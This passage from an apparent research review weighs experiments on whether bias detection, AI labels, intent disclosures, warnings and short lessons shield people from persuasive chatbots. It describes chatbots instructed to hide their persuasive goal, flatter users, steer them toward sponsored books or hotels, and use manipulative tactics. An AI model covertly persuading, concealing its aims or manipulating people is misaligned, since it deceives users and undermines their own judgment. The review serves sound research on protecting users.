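Fisher and colleagues added a variable to their regressions for whether participants noticed the chatbot's bias. It was not significant in any of the 12 tests, four on opinions and eight on budgets, and no p-value was below 0.2. They took this to suggest that the chatbots influenced people who noticed the bias about as much as those who did not.

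The researchers, however, scored opinion changes as liberal or conservative, not as toward or away from the chatbot's side. In a regression of this form, the coefficient for detection measures whether people who noticed a bias moved further to the right or left overall, whichever chatbot they had used. It does not measure whether they were influenced less.

Suppose that people who miss the slant move 2 points to the left with the liberal chatbot and 2 points to the right with the conservative one, while people who notice it do not move at all. Noticing the slant then protects people completely. But if equal numbers of those who miss it use each chatbot, their shifts cancel out and their average change is zero, the same as for those who notice it. The regression would therefore show no effect of detection.

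The cancellation is only partial where just one of the two chatbots had an effect, as with the topics that liberals support, but the method still makes any protection look roughly half as large as it is. The budget tests have the same flaw, because they compare changes in each spending area across both partisan chatbots. A suitable test would score each change by whether it went toward the chatbot's side, or include an interaction term, which lets a chatbot's effect differ between people who did and didn't notice its slant.

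The study was also small for this purpose. Fisher and colleagues chose its size to detect the effect of the chatbots, without allowing for dividing participants further by whether they detected the bias or by their knowledge of AI, and they acknowledge that this may explain the null result. Each combination of party and partisan chatbot had about 47 people, so splitting them by detection leaves groups of around 25.

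A better analysis of the same data, pooling both parties and both partisan chatbots, could still be informative. Suppose that the slant shifted people who missed it by half a standard deviation. By a rough calculation, the pooled test would have had about a 40% chance of detecting a difference if noticing the slant halved that shift, and a better than 90% chance if noticing eliminated it.

Even then, the comparison would not show what effect noticing the partisanship has. Detection came after exposure, so the comparison is open to post-treatment bias. People who answered the question correctly also differed from the rest. Among Democrats, 56% of those who answered correctly were women, compared with 76% of those who answered incorrectly. Among Republicans, those who answered correctly were about five years younger on average.

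Political agreement probably also affects whether people notice bias. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) found that both liberals and conservatives were worse at identifying biased statements that matched their own politics. Users of the slanted writing assistant in the 2023 experiment showed the same pattern. This can make noticing bias look harmful or protective when it has no effect.

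### Whether knowing about AI helped

Fisher and colleagues found more encouraging signs when they looked at users' knowledge of AI. At the end of the experiment, participants compared their knowledge of AI models with the general public's, and about 40% said they knew either a lot or more than most people. Among Democrats discussing a topic that conservatives support, greater knowledge had a significant coefficient of −0.79. Two of the eight budget tests were marginally significant. The researchers interpret these results as tentative evidence that knowledge reduces a slanted model's influence, and they recommend AI education.

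But this analysis has the same flaw as the one for detection. The coefficient of −0.79 means that, averaged over all three chatbots, Democrats who said they knew more about AI moved further in the liberal direction. For those who used the liberal chatbot, that is a move toward its side. Adding knowledge to the regression left the chatbots' estimated effects almost unchanged, at −0.88 and 1.03 instead of −0.85 and 0.98. The knowledgeable Democrats may have disliked covenant marriage or unilateralism more once they learned about these policies. They were also about six years younger than the other Democrats, which could account for such a difference.

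The significant result could also be a coincidence. The researchers ran 12 tests of AI knowledge, and only this one had a p-value below 0.05. If knowledge had no effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 46% chance of at least one such result.

The experiment did not randomly assign AI knowledge either, and people who report more of it differ from others in many ways. Among Republicans, 62% of those who reported more knowledge had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 35% of the rest, and 20% were women, compared with 54%. Self-ratings can also reflect confidence as much as knowledge, and talking with a persuasive or irritating chatbot could change how expert someone feels. Fisher and colleagues describe their findings on knowledge as a source of hypotheses, not as conclusions.

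### Beliefs about neutrality in other studies

Other researchers have asked whether AI more easily persuades people who consider it neutral. If so, that would suggest that recognizing a slant could protect users. In *Artificial Influence?* (2025), Natasha Goel and colleagues had ChatGPT argue against a false or unsupported belief that each participant held. The researchers told some of the 1,690 participants that they were talking with ChatGPT, others that they were talking with a human expert, and others that they were talking with a fellow survey respondent who disagreed with them.

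In *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025), the conversations reduced people's certainty in every group, and 29% switched to the accurate belief. People who thought they were talking with ChatGPT changed their minds no more than those who thought they were talking with another respondent, though the expert label did increase persuasion. Within the ChatGPT group, people who considered AI objective or knowledgeable were not detectably easier to persuade. Goel takes this as a sign that the content of the messages mattered more than their source.

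The researchers assigned the labels at random, so comparing them shows their causal effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison point out that comparing people with different views of AI doesn't show the effect of those views. People who think AI is objective may, for instance, also hold their political beliefs more firmly, which would make them harder to persuade and could hide a real effect of trust. DiGiuseppe and Robison therefore used random assignment to try to change people's beliefs about ChatGPT's neutrality, instead of only measuring them.

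In contrast, *Just the Facts*, the study of conspiracy beliefs, found that people who trusted AI more tended to change their beliefs somewhat more. Some of the people the AI failed to persuade complained that it lacked objectivity or trustworthiness. Of the people whose belief fell by 20 points or less, 22% included some kind of criticism in their explanations, compared with 6% of those whose belief fell further. But people gave these explanations after the conversation, so someone who had rejected the AI's argument for other reasons may have called it biased to justify the decision.

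People can also think better of one model than another without being influenced more by it. In *DeliberationBench*, with 4,088 participants, people rated DeepSeek-V3 as accurate and compelling and gave GPT-5 significantly lower ratings on most such qualities. Yet the models did not differ significantly overall in their effect on people's beliefs. The ratings concerned quality more than neutrality, so they are only indirect evidence about whether noticing a slant helps.

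The clearest evidence that people can recognize persuasion and still be swayed by it comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and randomly assigned 3,160 of its existing users to different versions. For eight weeks, one version briefly argued against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income.

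People rated the hidden version 0.12 standard deviations more biased than the unmodified chatbot, and it shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. They recognized the persuasion most easily in the open conversation, which they rated 1.28 standard deviations more biased than a conversation on an unrelated topic, but it shifted opinions about ten times as much, by 0.36 standard deviations.

Noticing the bias did not cause the larger shift. The open conversation contained far more argument, with a median of 212 words about basic income compared with 54 in conversations where the hidden version raised it, and 40% of the people assigned to the hidden version never saw the subject mentioned. Noticing may still have protected people, since the open conversation might have moved them even further if they had thought it impartial. But the result shows that a chatbot can have a large effect on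 people who, on average, find it much more biased than an ordinary one.

Velez and colleagues also measured trust in their chatbot before the persuasion began, which avoids the problem of asking afterwards. The hidden arguments moved people who trusted it by 0.060 standard deviations and the others by 0.021. This difference would be expected if suspicion protects people, but both effects are small and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

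## Telling users that a chatbot is an AI, and telling them it is meant to persuade

Comparing users who notice a slant with those who don't reveals little about whether knowing about it protects them, so other researchers have randomly chosen what to tell each user. The simplest notice, a label saying that the chatbot is an AI, has made little or no difference in most experiments. Two researchers tested this label and a notice that the chatbot was meant to persuade, using the same chatbot for both. The label had no measurable effect, while the notice about persuasion halved the shift in users' attitudes.

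### AI labels on written messages

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested labels on short written arguments. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read a message of about 100 words on one of four policy questions: geoengineering, drug imports, salaries for college athletes, or social media platforms' liability for what users post. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the messages, each with statistics and a quotation from an expert, and the researchers corrected the factual errors. They chose questions that few people argue about so that the messages would be likely to persuade, since otherwise the labels would have no effect to reduce.

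Everyone assigned to a question read the same text. One group was told that it came from an "expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", another was told that a human policy expert had written it, and a third was told nothing about the author. Participants picked a number from 1 to 10, supposedly to select the model or expert whose view they would read.

The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The average shift was 9.44 points with the AI label, 10.73 with the human label and 9.35 with no label, according to an earlier version of the paper (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025). The AI label's protection rate was therefore about −1%. After adjustment for people's initial opinions, the difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. Even at the favorable end of that interval, the label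 would have reduced the shift by less than a fifth.

The labels did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or how willing they were to share it. In an exception to the general pattern, the messages persuaded older participants about 3 points less under the AI label than under the human one.

Disbelief in the labels doesn't explain these results, because 92% of the people who saw one accepted it. That figure is somewhat high, since it includes anyone who had not questioned the authorship before the researchers raised the subject. The label gave most readers new information. In the group without one, only 31% thought an AI had written the message, while 39% thought a human had and the rest were unsure.

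The word "expert" may have mattered more. If some readers trusted the text less because a machine wrote it and others trusted it more because the machine was called an expert, the two reactions could have cancelled out. Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge that a plainer or more skeptical label might work differently.

### Whether people resist an AI more than a human

The persuader's identity might matter more in a conversation than on a page of text. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* by having GPT-4o argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or some other claim that they believed but most experts reject. The researchers told some participants that they were talking with an AI and others that it was an "expert". They also varied whether the model wrote in a human-like style.

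After two rounds of conversation, confidence in the conspiracy theories had fallen by 10 points out of 100 and confidence in the other claims by 5. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. Many participants did take the "expert" for a person. When they commented on the conversation afterwards, 45% clearly described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the others wrote too little to tell.

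Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor, which compares how well two statistical models predict the data. It favored a model that ignored both label and style by more than 500,000 to 1 over a model with six additional terms for the label, the style and their combinations. That ratio overstates the evidence about the label alone, because a Bayes factor penalizes a model for every term that doesn't improve its predictions.

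A later experiment with a similar design had a different result. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited British and American participants with negative views of COVID-19 vaccines, and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 argue against a COVID-19 conspiracy theory that each participant believed. Compared with a control group that chatted about the fire department, people who knew they were talking with an AI lowered their confidence in the theory by 7.9 points. Those who thought they were talking with a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker lowered it by 13.8 points. The effect was therefore 43% smaller among people who knew they were talking with an AI.

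Participants rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human and as more of a threat to their freedom to decide. Ballot and colleagues had expected people to be less defensive with a machine. They suggest that people care more about the source when their own health is at stake, and that the public may have become warier of AI since the experiment by Boissin and colleagues.

However, they also removed and replaced 87 participants who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of those who had been told so. They made no equivalent exclusion in the AI group. This is a form of post-treatment bias, and it probably left the human group more trusting. Some of the 43% may therefore come from the exclusions. Boissin and colleagues kept such doubters in their main analysis.

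Both experiments compared an acknowledged AI with a supposed human, so they mainly concern bots that pass for people. If Ballot and colleagues are right, a bot gains influence by posing as a human, and labeling it as an AI would remove that advantage. This doesn't apply to ChatGPT, whose users already know it is an AI.

### One chatbot with three kinds of disclosure

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the notices on a chatbot that was not disguised as a human. In late July 2026, a week before the EU began requiring chatbots to be identified as AI, they had 1,500 UK adults discuss policy proposals with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra. Each person was randomly assigned one of 60 proposals, and the survey described the conversation as outreach from a campaign supporting that proposal.

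The chatbot's hidden instructions were to win the user's support for the proposal, or to strengthen it if the user already agreed. It was to lead with facts, studies and expert opinions that the user probably didn't know, and not to reveal its goal. The notices were tested against a strong persuader, because this prompt had been the most persuasive of those in an earlier British experiment. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models using the same information-heavy strategy moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions, did.

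The control group of 509 people saw an ordinary chat window. Another 494 first saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and a statement that their partner was an AI chatbot, not a person. Banners above and below the conversation repeated that they were chatting with an AI.

The remaining 497 participants saw the same card with an intent disclosure added. A highlighted box began "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion" and named the position the chatbot would argue for. Participants also read that the chatbot was instructed not to tell them during the conversation that it was trying to persuade them. Below the box, the card quoted the first part of the hidden prompt and explained that the chatbot would use facts, evidence, data and expert opinions. The banner during the conversation repeated that the chatbot was instructed to change their opinion. Anyone who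 saw either card had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds.

Opinions moved toward the chatbot's side in all three groups:

| Notice | Average shift (0–100 scale) | Protection rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | – |
| AI label | 13.1 | −4% |
| AI label and intent disclosure | 6.3 | 50% |

The protection rates are 1 − 13.1/12.6, or about −4%, and 1 − 6.3/12.6, or 50%. When the researchers adjusted for initial opinions, the intent disclosure reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with no notice (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.2). That interval is about 35% to 73% of 12.6 points, so the true protection rate could be well above or below half, but it is very unlikely to be near zero.

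The experiment had no neutral chatbot, so some of the 12.6 points may come from merely thinking about the proposal. Regression to the mean is a smaller concern than in experiments where the model argues against each person's view. The researchers assigned the proposals without regard to people's opinions, and average initial support was close to 50, so the noise in people's first answers should roughly cancel out.

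### Testing whether the label was equivalent to no notice

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran the kind of equivalence test described earlier on the AI label, with bounds of 3.7 points in either direction. After adjustment for initial opinions, people who saw the label shifted 0.06 points more than people who saw nothing. The 90% confidence interval ran from −1.97 to 2.08, inside the bounds, so the two groups' shifts counted as equivalent (p = 0.002).

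The bounds were fairly wide, since removing 3.7 of the 12.6 points would be a protection rate of 29%. But the label would have passed the test even with bounds as narrow as 2.1 points, and the lower end of the interval corresponds to removing about a sixth of the shift.

The intent disclosure's benefit was consistent across topics. It appeared both in the half of the proposals on which the researchers expected people to be easier to persuade and in the other half. The estimated effect was protective for all 60 proposals, and the smallest reduction was 2 points. These estimates are weaker evidence than 60 separate confirmations, because only about 25 people discussed each proposal and the statistical method pulls each estimate toward the overall average to compensate for such small numbers.

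At the end of the survey, 79% of the people who had seen the intent disclosure recalled it correctly, compared with 98% for the simple AI label. Comparing those who remembered the disclosure with those who forgot it would introduce post-treatment bias, so the researchers used random assignment to estimate its effect on people who took it in. They divided its average effect relative to the AI label, 6.66 points, by the difference between the two groups in the share who remembered an intent disclosure. That difference was 77.7 percentage points, since about 1% of the label group wrongly remembered one, which gave an estimated effect of 8.57 points.

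This calculation assumes that the disclosure had no effect on people who couldn't recall it afterwards. Some of them may have read it, argued back and then forgotten it, in which case the estimate of 8.57 points is too high.

### How the disclosure changed people's reactions

The researchers also asked about the conversation and the campaign behind it. The next table shows how the AI label changed the answers compared with no notice, and how the intent disclosure changed them compared with the label alone. Warmth is rated from 0 to 100 and everything else from 1 to 7. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

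| Measure | AI label compared with no notice | Intent disclosure compared with AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion knowledge | −0.14* | +0.71 |
| Counterarguing | +0.15* | +0.49 |
| Perceived manipulation | +0.05* | +0.62 |
| Anger | +0.02* | +0.13* |
| Warmth toward the chatbot | +1.35* | −5.02 |
| Acceptability of the campaign's methods | −0.05* | −0.34 |
| Support for penalizing the campaign | −0.04* | +0.35 |

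The AI label changed none of these reactions significantly. The intent disclosure had its largest effect on persuasion knowledge, which is people's awareness that someone is trying to persuade them and how. It raised this by about half a standard deviation. People who saw the disclosure also reported looking for flaws in the chatbot's arguments and thinking of contrary information more often, but they didn't become noticeably angrier. This fits the theory that people resist persuasion once they recognize it.

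The chat transcripts support the survey answers. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr searched participants' messages for phrases such as "I disagree" and "not convinced". Of the people who saw the intent disclosure, 15.5% used at least one such phrase, compared with 7.1% of those who saw no notice and 7.5% of those who saw only the label. They also sent slightly more messages, averaging 3.4 against 3.0 in the control group. Their views shifted less even though the chatbot had more opportunities to persuade them.

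It is harder to show that counterarguing caused the smaller shift, because participants were asked about it after giving their final opinion. Those who had not changed their minds may have been more inclined to remember arguing back.

The disclosure hurt the campaign modestly. People who had read the chatbot's instructions still rated the campaign's methods about 4.5 out of 7 for acceptability, slightly above the midpoint.

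An automated fact-check of 12,681 claims the chatbot made in the conversations classified 95.7% as accurate, with little difference among the three groups. The disclosure therefore made people more resistant to information that was one-sided but mostly accurate. The smaller shift in their attitudes means that the campaign had less influence on them, but not necessarily that their opinions were better informed.

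### Why the label added nothing

When asked whom they had talked with, 98% of the control group, which saw no AI label, correctly chose an AI chatbot, as did 99% of the other two groups. Almost 30% of the control group wrongly remembered seeing a label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that the label told people little they didn't already know. The high recall rate makes it unlikely that participants overlooked the label.

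Redundancy can't be the whole explanation, because most readers without a label in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues did not realize that an AI had written the message, and the label still made no difference. A more general explanation is that learning that the source is an AI gives people no particular reason to doubt an argument. An AI can be impartial or have instructions to push one side, and readers can't learn which from the label, but they can from the intent disclosure, which also identifies the side.

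Labeling a chatbot as AI was just as ineffective against flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behavior as reasonable and justified. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation that read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The banner had no detectable effect on their trust in the chatbot, how far they thought they were in the right, or their willingness to apologize and make amends.

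Two stronger banners added that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and one also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being. Both banners made people trust the chatbot less and consider it less objective, but neither reliably changed how people judged their own behavior.

The result doesn't rule out a small benefit. The stronger banners reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, and the confidence intervals extended to reductions of about 0.2, beyond the 0.15 that Ibrahim and colleagues had set as the smallest effect they cared about. A protection rate can't be calculated because everyone talked with the flattering chatbot and nobody rated their own behavior beforehand.

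The banners also disclosed less than the intent disclosure did. They said the chatbot "may" agree with the user, when it had instructions to take the user's side. That difference might explain part of the gap between the two experiments, though flattery about a personal quarrel may also be harder to resist than an argument about public policy.

### How far the intent disclosure's success may extend

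The intent disclosure in the British experiment revealed the chatbot's position, its method and its instruction to hide its goal all at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Revealing the instruction to hide the goal may have especially weakened the chatbot's influence, since concealment is itself a reason for suspicion. If a campaign let its chatbot speak openly about its purpose, the disclosure would be less alarming and might protect people less.

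Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also selected proposals on which an earlier chatbot had been relatively persuasive, so their results provide little evidence about questions on which people rarely change their minds. They kept the set varied by taking four proposals from each of 15 policy areas. They tested one model with one style of persuasion, and measured opinions immediately afterwards. People who saw such a card every day might stop reading it. The card's honesty also depends on whoever writes it, so the researchers argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

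Another limit is that participants had to complete two rounds of conversation before they could move on. Outside an experiment, some people would close the window as soon as they read the card, so the disclosure would protect people more than the 50% figure suggests. Many others would never have the conversation. Velez and colleagues point out that experiments with assigned conversations measure how persuasive a chatbot is once a persuasive conversation takes place. Five weeks into their study of everyday use, the chatbot had brought up basic income with only about a third of the users it was supposed to influence.

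Telling people that a chatbot was meant to persuade them had much less effect in an experiment on shopping. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book to keep, and secretly designated a random fifth of the catalog as sponsored. When a chatbot had instructions to steer people toward the sponsored books, 61.2% chose one. When the researchers warned people beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and marked each one as "Sponsored", 55.5% did, a difference that was not statistically significant.

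When a chatbot listed the sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of people chose one. Active persuasion therefore added 34.4 percentage points. The warning and labels removed 5.7 of those points, a protection rate of about 17%, with a rough 95% confidence interval from slightly below zero to about 36%. That interval barely overlaps with the British experiment's, so the difference between the two results is unlikely to be due to chance.

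The shoppers had less reason to resist, because a promoted book may be just as enjoyable as any other. They were also told less. A "Sponsored" tag shows which product someone wants to sell, but not that the chatbot has instructions to talk the customer into buying it, and many people did not infer this themselves. Afterwards, Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether the chatbot had been biased and, if so, which books it had favored. Each person's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias. Even with the warning and the tags, the average score was only 35%.

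## General warnings and short lessons about how language models persuade

In an experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, disclosing a chatbot's intent by describing its instructions halved its persuasive effect. Only someone who knows the instructions can write such a notice, and a campaign that wants to persuade people secretly won't provide one. A school, newspaper or browser could give a general warning about language models without the operator's cooperation, and could use the same text for every model. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that general warnings reduce a chatbot's influence when people read them just before a conversation, but the main estimate of the size of that reduction is less certain than it appears.

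### A general warning before political conversations

Orchinik and Rand tested a general warning in two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. Before talking with a chatbot, people in the warned groups read a few sentences about large language models that did not refer to that particular chatbot. They read that these models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that besides making honest mistakes they can have "motives beyond just providing accurate information". They also read that people can prompt the models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasize one side of an issue.

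In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which relied on facts for some participants and on emotional appeals for others. Before and after the conversation, they answered four questions about new construction and zoning. They also chose whether $100 should go to a nonprofit that fights gentrification or one that promotes mixed-use development. Orchinik and Rand combined the five answers into a score from 0 to 100. People who had read the warning ended up 1.81 points further from the model's side than people who had not (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 2.89).

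The second experiment used another company's model, Grok 4.5. Each of the 1,216 participants discussed one of 15 political questions, such as whether to raise the federal minimum wage or whether murderers should receive the death penalty. One group saw no warning, and another saw the general warning. A third saw the general warning followed by a specific warning that the AI had instructions to persuade them to agree, or to disagree, with the question they were about to discuss.

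The general warning reduced the shift by 3.23 points (−0.04 to 6.51) and the combined version by 3.50 points (0.06 to 6.93). The general warning's result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance and the combined version's just passes it, but the two are almost equally strong evidence. Together with the first experiment, these results make it unlikely that the warnings had no effect. Orchinik and Rand report that their team has run no other experiments on such warnings for political persuasion, so they have no unpublished failures that would weaken this evidence.

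In the second experiment, 7.9% of the unwarned group dropped out after random assignment, compared with 10.3% of those given the general warning and 11.6% of those given the specific one. If the warnings made people who would have reacted differently from the rest more likely to quit, the groups were no longer fully comparable. The first experiment lost only about 1% of each group, so dropout can't explain its result.

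### Why naming the direction may have added little

The specific warning removed only 0.27 points more than the general one, but that doesn't establish that the two work equally well. Judging from the test that Orchinik and Rand report, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −3 to 3 points, so naming the model's side could have nearly doubled the general warning's protection or cancelled most of it.

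If the two warnings really work about equally well, the setting may explain why. Someone who reads that people can prompt models to manipulate users, and then immediately meets a chatbot with views on immigration, will probably suspect that chatbot. People may therefore have learned from the general warning much of what the specific one said. The chatbot's first reply would also usually have shown which side it was on.

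The effect on trust fits this explanation. The general warning was about all language models, but the warnings lowered people's trust in generative AI by only 0.83 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant (the interval runs from a fall of 2.35 points to a rise of 0.69). Participants may have applied the warning mainly to the chatbot they were using.

If so, the same text might have less effect at the bottom of a web page, or in a lesson taken a year earlier, because nothing would connect it to a particular conversation. Naming the direction of a slant might also matter more when the slant is hard to spot, as it was with the partisan chatbots that Fisher and colleagues studied.

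### How a reduction of two points became 48%

Orchinik and Rand found that the warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%), and that the general warning alone reduced it by 45.9%. But when they pooled the results in points, the warnings reduced attitude change by 2.06 points. The average shift without a warning was 8.42 points, so this is a reduction of 24%, about half of the 48.1%.

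The two figures differ because Orchinik and Rand averaged many separate percentages instead of dividing one overall average by another. They did this because unwarned people shifted much more in some conditions than in others. They calculated a percentage for each warning within each part of the experiments, which gave two from the housing experiment, one for each style of argument, and 30 from the other, one for each warning on each topic. When averaging these 32 percentages, they gave more weight to those that appeared more precise.

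A warning's average percentage reduction across topics can differ from its percentage reduction in total persuasion. Suppose a warning cuts the shift in users' views from 4 points to 2 on one topic and from 16 to 14 on another. The reductions are 50% and 12.5%, which average 31%, but the total shift falls from 20 points to 16, a reduction of 20%. Both figures are valid, the first as the warning's effect on an average topic and the second as the share of all the persuasion it prevented.

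Small groups cause a more serious problem. The second experiment had about 81 people per topic, or 27 in each group, and averages from so few people vary a lot by chance. Suppose the true shift on each of two topics is 12 points without a warning and 9 with one, so that the true protection rate is 25%. By luck, one unwarned group shifts by 16 points and the other by 8:

| | Unwarned shift | Warned shift | Reduction | Weight in the average |
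|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic A | 16 | 9 | 44% | 87% |
| Topic B | 8 | 9 | −13% | 13% |

The weights come from the usual formula for the precision of a ratio, assuming all four groups are equally noisy. Topic A's unwarned group happened to shift a lot, which makes the warning look more effective. The large shift also makes the percentage look more precise, because dividing by a larger number shrinks the margin of error. The overestimate therefore gets about seven times the weight of the underestimate, and the weighted average is 37% instead of 25%.

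Statisticians have found this problem with a closely related measure, the logarithm of a ratio. *Simulation study of estimating between-study variance and overall effect in meta-analyses* (2019) warns that weighting studies by precision can cause considerable bias when their estimates are related to their margins of error, and tests weights based only on sample size as a remedy.

There is some evidence that this happened here. The warnings' effect was about three standard errors from zero when Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points, but more than eight when they pooled percentages from the same participants. Percentages can be more precise if a warning removes a similar share of the shift everywhere, but such a large gain is probably partly due to the weighting.

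The 24% figure, which is 2.06 points divided by 8.42, isn't reliable either, because the two averages probably weight the experiments differently. The 2.06 points are close to the result of the housing experiment, which was more precise and so probably counts for most of that average. The 8.42 points probably draw more evenly on both experiments. If unwarned people in the housing experiment shifted by only 5 points, for example, the 1.81-point reduction there was a protection rate of 36%. The confidence interval for the 8.42 points is also very wide, from 0.50 to 16.34. A separate percentage for each whole experiment would avoid most of these problems, since groups of 400 to 1,000 people give a much more stable denominator than groups of 27.

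Regression to the mean probably accounts for some of the 8.42 points, which makes the warnings look less effective than they were. If it accounted for 2 points, the warnings removed 2.06 of the remaining 6.42, or 32%.

This distortion was probably smaller in the housing experiment. Orchinik and Rand chose the model's side from a participant's answer to one question but measured the shift as an average over five, so an unusually high first answer to that question had only a fifth of its full effect on the score. In the second experiment, they used the same question to choose the side and to measure the shift.

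All of this evidence is consistent with warnings reducing persuasion by between a quarter and a half. That is a useful reduction for a few sentences of text, but the evidence isn't enough to say that a warning halves persuasion.

### A lesson in which people play the model

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a longer form of general education, a lesson of about 15 minutes called LLMimic in which people play the part of a language model in training. They first predict the next word of a text, and some examples show how models pick up manipulative language and stereotypes, such as assuming that a nurse is a woman. Next, they learn to answer questions by imitating sample answers, and produce messages that use logic and credibility to persuade someone to lose weight. Finally, they pick whichever of two answers a scoring system would prefer, and see how models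 use emotion and personal details to persuade. A score on the screen changes with each choice.

Of the 274 participants, 141 took the lesson and 133 watched an 11-minute video about the history of AI. Each person then talked with one of three chatbots. The first asked for a donation to Save the Children, and the second tried to get money without naming a particular cause. The third helped people book a hotel in New York and promoted certain hotels as "Featured". The researchers told participants that no real money was involved but asked them to act as if it were.

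| Chatbot | Success rate after the video | Success rate after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Charity donation | 75.9% | 69.2% |
| Money without a cause | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| Hotel booking | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| All three | 59.4% | 48.2% |

The lesson cut a chatbot's odds of success by 42%, after adjustment for education, experience with AI and similar traits. Odds are the number of people who gave in divided by the number who did not, so they fall by a larger percentage than the share of people who gave in. That share fell by 11.2 percentage points, or 19% of its original level. The lesson may have protected more than 19% of the people a chatbot would otherwise have persuaded, because some people would have donated or picked a featured hotel without any persuasion. The experiment had no neutral chatbot to show how many.

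The evidence is also fairly weak. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in odds runs from 4% to 65%. By a rough calculation, the difference between the groups just misses statistical significance without the adjustment. The difference was not significant for any of the three chatbots on its own. Fan and colleagues also dropped 37 people who failed a second attention check. This check was about the conversation, so it came after the lesson, and excluding people at that stage can cause post-treatment bias.

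People who took the lesson rated their own AI literacy higher than those who watched the video, averaging 55.2 versus 51.4 on a ten-question scale that runs from 10 to 70. But people with higher ratings gave in about as often as others, and the researchers attributed almost none of the lesson's effect to literacy. Trust in AI didn't explain the effect either, since trust fell by similar amounts in both groups.

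Answers to individual questions suggest why literacy explained so little. People who took the lesson felt much more able to explain how AI learns from data, but not significantly more able to notice or prevent an AI's influence on them. Those last two abilities seem more relevant to resisting a chatbot.

Alternatively, the lesson may have worked mainly as a long warning. It showed people examples of AI persuasion shortly before a chatbot tried to persuade them, while the history video showed none. If so, a few sentences might have worked as well. To find out, researchers would need to add a third group that reads only a short warning, and test people again weeks later, when a lesson should have an advantage over a warning.

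The lesson reduced donations to a real charity and payments to a chatbot that offered no cause by similar amounts, 6.7 and 6.2 percentage points. Fan and colleagues still see signs of discernment. Among people who paid, those who had taken the lesson gave more to the charity (an average of $72, compared with $63) and less to the other chatbot ($43, compared with $61). But this comparison includes only people the chatbots had already persuaded, which again risks post-treatment bias, and only 11 people in each group paid the chatbot without a cause.

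### Briefings before a conversation and alerts during it

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) compared teaching users in advance with alerting them to particular messages. In the study, 150 people planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics at ten fixed points. For example, it flattered the user, claimed to remember the smell of bread, and praised a hotel that was more expensive and worse rated than the alternative.

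Two groups first read a briefing that defined five such tactics, and one of them also wrote an example. Two other groups had a cartoon dog beside the chat instead of a briefing. When a separate AI model detected a tactic, the dog barked, named the tactic and asked the user to reconsider the exchange. One of these groups could dismiss the alert, while the other had to write a reply before continuing.

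| Group | Share of manipulative suggestions followed |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Alerts that users could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Alerts that required a reply | 63.0% |

Only the alerts that users could dismiss had a statistically significant effect. But the briefings came close to significance, and each group had only 30 people, so the experiment doesn't show that alerts work better than a briefing. By a rough calculation, the 6.3-point difference between the dismissible alerts and the plain briefing has a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 17. Writing something, whether beforehand or in reply to an alert, gave no detectable extra protection.

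The dog also barked at about 4 of the 18 messages in which the researchers had planned no manipulation. Some of the alerts' benefit may therefore have come from frequent reminders to be careful instead of correct detection. The tags that Smith and colleagues tested were more accurate than the dog's alerts because they came from the chatbot's own plan.

As with the lesson, people's behavior changed without a matching change in measured awareness. Participants could flag any message they thought manipulative, but 80% never flagged any of the planned attempts, and the alerts did not make flagging more common. People may have seen little point in flagging a message that an alert had already marked. They may also resist persuasion without thinking much about the persuader. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, people who had the tags challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5% of their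 messages, but argued with its claims in 28%.

### Verification buttons beside a chatbot

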